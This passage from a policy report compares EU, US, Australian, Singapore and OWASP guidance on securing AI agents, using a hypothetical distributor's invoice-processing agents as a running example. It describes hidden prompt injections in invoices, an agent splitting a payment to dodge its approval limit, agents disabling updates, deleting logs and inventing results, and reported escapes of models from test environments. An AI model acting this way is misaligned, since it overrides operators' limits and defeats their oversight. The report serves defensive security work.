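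The second report, on the state of cybersecurity in the Union, appeared on 10 November. ENISA gave member states an average of 71.53 out of 100 for their cybersecurity maturity, capabilities and resources, according to EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026). Kitson's *European cyber security watchdog* (2026) reports that the agency named geopolitical instability and advances in AI as the two main influences on the threat. Anadolu Ajansı's *AB Siber Güvenlik Ajansı* describes AI as a multiplier of threats, and Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) emphasises that attackers are taking less time to exploit flaws. Both reports are assessments, not the guidance promised under action 4.

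ENISA's internal AI policy contains more usable rules. The public version (ENISA, 2026) allows six supporting uses of AI, generally requires approved tools, and tells staff to record their prompts where applicable. It forbids staff to enter the agency's financial data into AI tools, except models that the Commission runs internally. An agent that processed ENISA's invoices with an outside company's model would therefore break the rules.

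The policy doesn't mention agents, however, and some of its rules are written for AI that produces text for a person to read. Staff must verify the output before using it, but they can't do this if an agent has already made a payment. A request for a new use must state the data sources, the expected output and who will receive it, but not which accounts the tool can log in to or what it can change. The policy also sorts AI by the AI Act's risk levels and gives "workflow automation tools" as an example of minimal risk. These tools may pose minimal risk to people's fundamental rights, but one with a bank login is a serious security risk.

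### Does Europe have a governance gap?

Csernatoni and Pawlak believe Europe has to adapt much faster. They say cybersecurity frameworks assume human attackers, identifiable operators and attacks that unfold in sequence, whereas agents can scout a network, find flaws and exploit them in continuous cycles. Defenders' access to advanced models is also not guaranteed, since a US export-control order temporarily cut off Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026. Csernatoni and Pawlak recommend real-time monitoring, investment in AI defences and less dependence on American models.

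The Commission agrees with much of this. Its plan includes AI defences and European frontier models, which it expects to need hundreds of billions of euros. It disagrees about existing law, which it considers robust if implemented effectively.

Some of the evidence Csernatoni and Pawlak cite supports the Commission. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated intrusion, but it struggled against a hardened and actively defended network. Ordinary precautions of the kind NIS2 requires therefore still helped, although newer models may do better against them.

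The Commission's condition of full implementation has not yet been met, though. The Commission tells member states to write NIS2 into national law "as a matter of urgency", which implies that some have not finished. Most duties under the Cyber Resilience Act do not apply yet either, so nobody can yet observe how robust the framework is when fully implemented.

Both positions need adjusting for organisations that run agents. Real-time monitoring could catch a suspicious payment, but hidden instructions can mislead a European language model too. Fully implementing NIS2 wouldn't remove that risk either, because the directive doesn't specifically require the distributor to test its mail agent with such instructions.

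The Commission could presumably address that gap without a new law by adding controls for agents to its detailed NIS2 rules for digital providers. For example, it could require testing of any agent that reads messages from strangers and can trigger a payment.

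## Guidance written for agents outside the EU

Authorities outside the EU have published detailed advice on securing agents. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which it wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate and four other agencies. The guide lists the main readers for each part of its advice, who may be developers, vendors or operators. The electricity distributor, which buys and runs its invoice agents, can therefore start with the parts on deployment and operation.

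### Five groups of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five groups.

**Privilege risks** arise when an agent has more access than its task needs. For example, a calendar bot might be able to read everybody's meetings when it only needs those of the person asking.

**Design and configuration risks** begin before the agent starts work. In the guide's scenario, a company adds an outside scheduling component to its customer support agent without properly reviewing what the component can access. The system checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker who takes over the component can use account functions that should have required a new check for every request. Because little separates the company's agents from each other, the attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

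**Behaviour risks** include agents that satisfy the wording of a goal but defeat its purpose. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might disable security updates because they require a restart. The agencies also put prompt injection in this group, so the group covers both attacks and failures that need no attacker.

**Structural risks** come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. In the agencies' hypothetical example, planning, retrieval and execution agents keep handing each other vague subtasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. One agent also picks a malicious tool, whose output contains instructions that compromise a second agent.

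**Accountability risks** make it hard to explain an outcome. If several agents together approve an incorrect payment, each may have a record of its own step, but nobody can tell which step or design choice caused the error.

### What the agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates. They also want companies to keep a registry of approved agents and their roles, regularly compare it with the agents that are actually running, and block any agent or key that isn't listed. The NIS2 regulation for digital providers already requires unique identities and a register of access rights. The comparison with running agents is a useful addition because it can reveal an agent that an employee set up without telling anyone.

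The agencies also say that an agent may not change its own privileges, and that it may not start an unapproved delegation without an expiry time and a record of who granted what. If the distributor's matching agent creates a sub-agent to check 40 cable invoices, the sub-agent's access might end after ten minutes, but the record would still link the sub-agent to the matching agent a year later.

To limit an agent's autonomy, developers should define which steps it may take and separate the roles of planning, reading and acting. Operators should add explicit "do-not-do" rules and enforce limits in the interfaces to other systems, where the agent cannot override them, as with a read-only login for an email agent.

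The agencies recommend a staged rollout that starts with little access and independence and adds more as the operators learn how the agent behaves. After a failure, the company takes some of that access away. The distributor might begin by letting the mail agent extract invoice data while a clerk checks every field. The guide sets no thresholds for moving to the next stage, so an inspector could confirm that stages exist but would struggle to show that the company had moved too fast.

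The agencies advise operators to log tool calls, memory use, decisions and the model's internal reasoning, and to look for differences between what an agent said it would do and what it did. Agents should have no write access to these logs. The agencies admit that the logs become very large and repetitive, which makes the useful parts hard to find.

The agencies recommend human approval for actions that have a high impact or where an error would be serious, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A person should also review any request to delete logs before the agent can proceed. This rule would have stopped the update agent in the agencies' scenario from deleting the firewall logs. The agencies acknowledge that agents can work faster than people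 can monitor them, but they don't say how many approvals one employee can reasonably handle in a day.

### Which controls are new?

The table matches the guide's controls to the eight threats. "Ordinary" means that security teams used the control before anyone had agents.

| Threat to agents | Main controls in the guide | Ordinary or new? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or over-broad credentials | A key for each agent, short-lived credentials, least privilege | Ordinary |
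| Flaws in ordinary software | Secure development, isolation, simulated break-ins | Ordinary |
| Compromised tools and components | Approved list of tools and versions; tool descriptions without persuasive language | List ordinary; rule on descriptions new |
| Indirect prompt injection | Filters for hostile instructions, a ranking of instructions, checks on tool responses | Mostly new |
| Memory poisoning | Not named; monitoring of memory, return to an earlier version | Monitoring of memory new |
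| Harm within granted permissions | Human approval, forbidden actions, tests for loopholes in goals | Approval ordinary; loophole tests new |
| Spread between agents | Segmentation, authenticated messages, tests of several agents together | Group tests new |
| Lost attribution | Shared log of agents' exchanges, records of delegation, sources and tools | Logging ordinary; most of the content new |

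Much of the guide applies ordinary security to a new kind of account. TechInformed, a technology news site, sees the identity controls as part of "zero trust", an established approach in which a system checks every request, even those from inside the network. An appendix lists measures a company should have in place before deploying any agent, including expiring credentials, integrity checks on messages and tested incident plans.

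The ordinary controls are also easier to check. An inspector can compare an agent's tools with the approved list in a few minutes. The inspector can also see whether the company has a filter for hostile instructions, but can't easily tell whether the filter is good enough. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners concede that weaknesses in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". The guide therefore does well on the second question of the coverage test, naming the threats, and unevenly on the third, specifying a control that an outsider could check.

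### Advice for groups of agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give far more attention to multi-agent systems than ENISA does in its 2023 framework. They warn that one compromised agent can spread false information, exploit other agents' trust and use hidden channels. They want agents to prove their identity to each other and strict limits whenever one agent hands work to another.

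The agencies also recommend testing agents with and without other agents present. Vaid's experiments on cheating support this advice. For the system as a whole, the agencies suggest System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method for finding dangerous interactions between components. Analysts could use it to find the route from a stranger's email to the bank even if each agent along it works correctly.

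The guide's recommendation on approvals is weaker. The agencies propose that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and they add a person only when the stakes are high. Agents that share a model may all approve the same fraudulent payment. The guide does not recommend using different models or independent sources of information for these approvals, although its general advice on outputs includes checking critical facts against several sources.

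### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies do not believe that their controls make agents safe for every use, and they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also advise never giving agents broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They say that until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly and should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The agencies also suggest that organisations consider simplifying or dropping repetitive processes. The Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), still had the low-risk limit after a revision in September.

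For the distributor, reading and matching invoices is arguably low-risk if the invoices contain nothing confidential. Releasing a payment is harder to defend because the company may not get the money back. A cautious reader of the guide would have the payment agent prepare the transfer and an employee release it.

The guide advises companies to keep agents to low-risk tasks, but it also describes approval procedures for high-stakes actions, which a company following that advice would hardly need. The agencies probably expect many organisations to go further, and they note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They don't define "low-risk", so companies have to judge each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and whether they can reverse it.

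### NIST's initiative and its missing overlays

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical guidance that organisations in many countries use voluntarily. Its page *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (February 2026) describes work to help industry write standards, support open protocols for communication between agents, and research agents' identity and security. The initiative contains no controls that a company could apply. Its first consultations closed in March and April, and it does not appear to have produced a standard for agents so far.

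One of those consultations was NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026). NIST asked only about agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, according to Hansen, a reporter at MeriTalk. It excluded chatbots and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, which limited the request to securing AI systems.

The replies show why a standard may take time. The Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank, found in its review *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) that respondents considered continuous monitoring essential but immature. Several wanted human oversight to increase with an agent's autonomy and the stakes. Trade associations asked for voluntary guidance that does not prescribe particular measures. Such guidance would suit companies with unusual systems but leave inspectors little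 to check.

NIST's second project could become more useful to the distributor. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls, and an "overlay" selects and adapts controls from it for a particular use. In August 2025, NIST proposed five overlays for AI. One is for single agents, such as office and coding assistants, and another is for several agents that coordinate a complex workflow, according to Digital Health Insights.

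Neither agent overlay seems to exist yet, even as a public draft. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both as "proposed use cases" on 20 October 2026. The only outline on the page was for predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications. The page's title follows an executive order of 29 September, which requires US government departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

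### Rogue agents

The third text, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), is finished and sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It appeared in October, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed over the summer that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, according to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). The press soon called the subject "rogue AI agents", as in Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026).

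The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The three agencies add that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. An invoice agent does not closely match that description, but one of the document's definitions is useful for any operator.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits. They give unauthorised financial transactions as an example. Suppose a payment agent may pay up to €5,000 without approval. It receives a genuine invoice for €12,000 and, to finish the job, splits it into three payments of €4,000. This fits the American definition, but it is doubtful whether it counts as an incident under NIS2, because the records are accurate and every system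 worked. The American definition therefore better covers harm that an agent causes while acting within its permissions.

It also excludes actions that an attacker told the agent to take. If a hidden sentence in the invoice had told the agent to split the payment, the agencies would treat the action as instructed and would not regard the agent's behaviour as the primary cause. The distinction makes sense for research into why agents misbehave, but it is hard to apply when an accountant has just found three odd payments and nobody has yet read the invoice's hidden white text. The distributor should suspend the payment agent in both cases and classify the incident later.

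Johnson reports that the agencies also caution against relying only on AI to monitor AI. Earlier that month, the president of METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, had told Congress that leading developers were doing almost exactly that because people cannot read all the data.

The debate continued into December, when Parnes (2026) argued in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the document leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The practices include a channel for reports from affected outsiders and coordination with them, but those steps depend on the organisation whose agent caused the harm. If another company's agent broke into the distributor's network, the distributor's immediate protection would be its own ordinary security.

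More general advice may follow. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants. It lists future work that includes updating NIST's general guide to incident response and clarifying the responsibilities of those who develop, deploy and use AI.

### One control in detail

Under the first practice, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting an agent's network access to a strict list of permitted addresses where possible, and sending all of its traffic through a monitored gateway. For the distributor's mail agent, this could work as follows:

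1. The security team lists what the agent needs to reach: the mail server, the language model and the matching agent.
2. It configures the network so that the agent's machine can connect only to the gateway.
3. The gateway passes on requests to the listed addresses, refuses all others and records both.
4. A refused request sets off an alert, since an agent doing its normal work has little reason to make one.

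A fraudster emails an invoice with a hidden instruction to put the distributor's purchase prices into a web address and open that address. The model follows the instruction, but the gateway blocks the request. The log records the time and the address, which should help the security team find the email. An inspector can test the control by trying to open an unlisted address from the agent's machine, then checking the log for the blocked request.

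The control has limits. The gateway would still deliver a false approval to the matching agent, because that agent's address is on the list. If the list includes a file-sharing service, the fraudster may be able to get the prices out through it. An agent that researches suppliers on the open web can't work with a list of three addresses. If the mail agent runs on its provider's servers, the provider has to operate the gateway.

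Lists of permitted addresses are much older than agents, and the agencies link this one to an item on network protection in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Nine of the ten technical controls under the first practice refer to existing NIST documents. The exception is the advice to give agents clear instructions about their task and its limits, which is worth following but is the weakest of the ten against hidden instructions.

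### Singapore and OWASP

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and has four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and helping end users act responsibly. Its main addition is its attention to people. It warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has usually been right. An employee who approves 300 payments a day faces this risk.

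The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, comes from a non-profit organisation that has long published lists of common software weaknesses. It is aimed more at developers and security testers than at managers. Its ten entries include agent goal hijacking, tool misuse, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures. The six agencies don't use the term "memory poisoning". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners include the OWASP list in their further reading.

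### Using foreign advice under EU law

An EU company may follow any of these texts, but none is a harmonised standard, so following them does not give the company a presumption of conformity. A manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act or a provider under the AI Act can use the six-agency guide in its risk assessment, but must still show that its product meets the law's requirements.

The texts can still serve as evidence of good practice. Under NIS2, organisations must take the state of the art into account when they choose security measures, and official advice from six agencies reasonably indicates what that is. If the distributor lists hidden instructions in invoices as a threat in its risk assessment, it can record that an employee must confirm every new bank account, cite the agencies' advice on high-impact actions as the reason, and attach results from tests with 200 invoices. This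 gives the national authority something specific to examine, though the authority does not have to accept it as sufficient.

Such evidence can also count against the company. If the distributor cites the guide but lets its payment agent release transfers alone, an inspector can point out that the same guide limits agents to low-risk tasks. In the United States, plaintiffs' lawyers cite voluntary NIST guidance as evidence of the care an industry should take, according to the National Law Review. European courts and authorities do not have to treat an American document this way, but a company would find it harder to argue that a threat was unforeseeable if several governments had described it.

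Foreign procedures do not replace European ones, either. One of the ten American practices is to notify the government, but a company covered by NIS2 must still report to its own national authority or response team.

### Do overlapping lists burden defenders?

A security team could reasonably complain that there are too many of these texts. The six-agency guide alone contains more than 100 recommendations and refers readers to OWASP, NIST and several other catalogues. A small company that checked three agents against every list might spend so much time on paperwork that it never restricts the payment agent's login.

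The lists largely agree. The six agencies, the American incident practices, Singapore's framework and OWASP all recommend that companies restrict what an agent can access, and the first three also recommend human control over serious actions. One well-designed limit on the payment agent would therefore satisfy the advice in several documents. Companies that already use NIST controls would have even less to do, because the guidance includes cross-references to those controls.

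The terminology is less consistent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use "rogue agents" mainly for compromised agents that spread harm to others. Journalists apply "rogue" to the incidents that NIST, NSA and CISA describe, in which nobody instructed the agent to misbehave. Two companies could therefore each report "one rogue agent" when one had suffered an attack and the other a spontaneous failure.

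A company can avoid most of the duplication by keeping one list of its controls, with a column for the documents that recommend each one. The distributor would enter "new bank accounts need an employee's confirmation" once, with the name of the person responsible and the date of the last test. When NIST publishes an overlay for agents, the distributor can cite the overlay on that line and look for controls it doesn't yet have.
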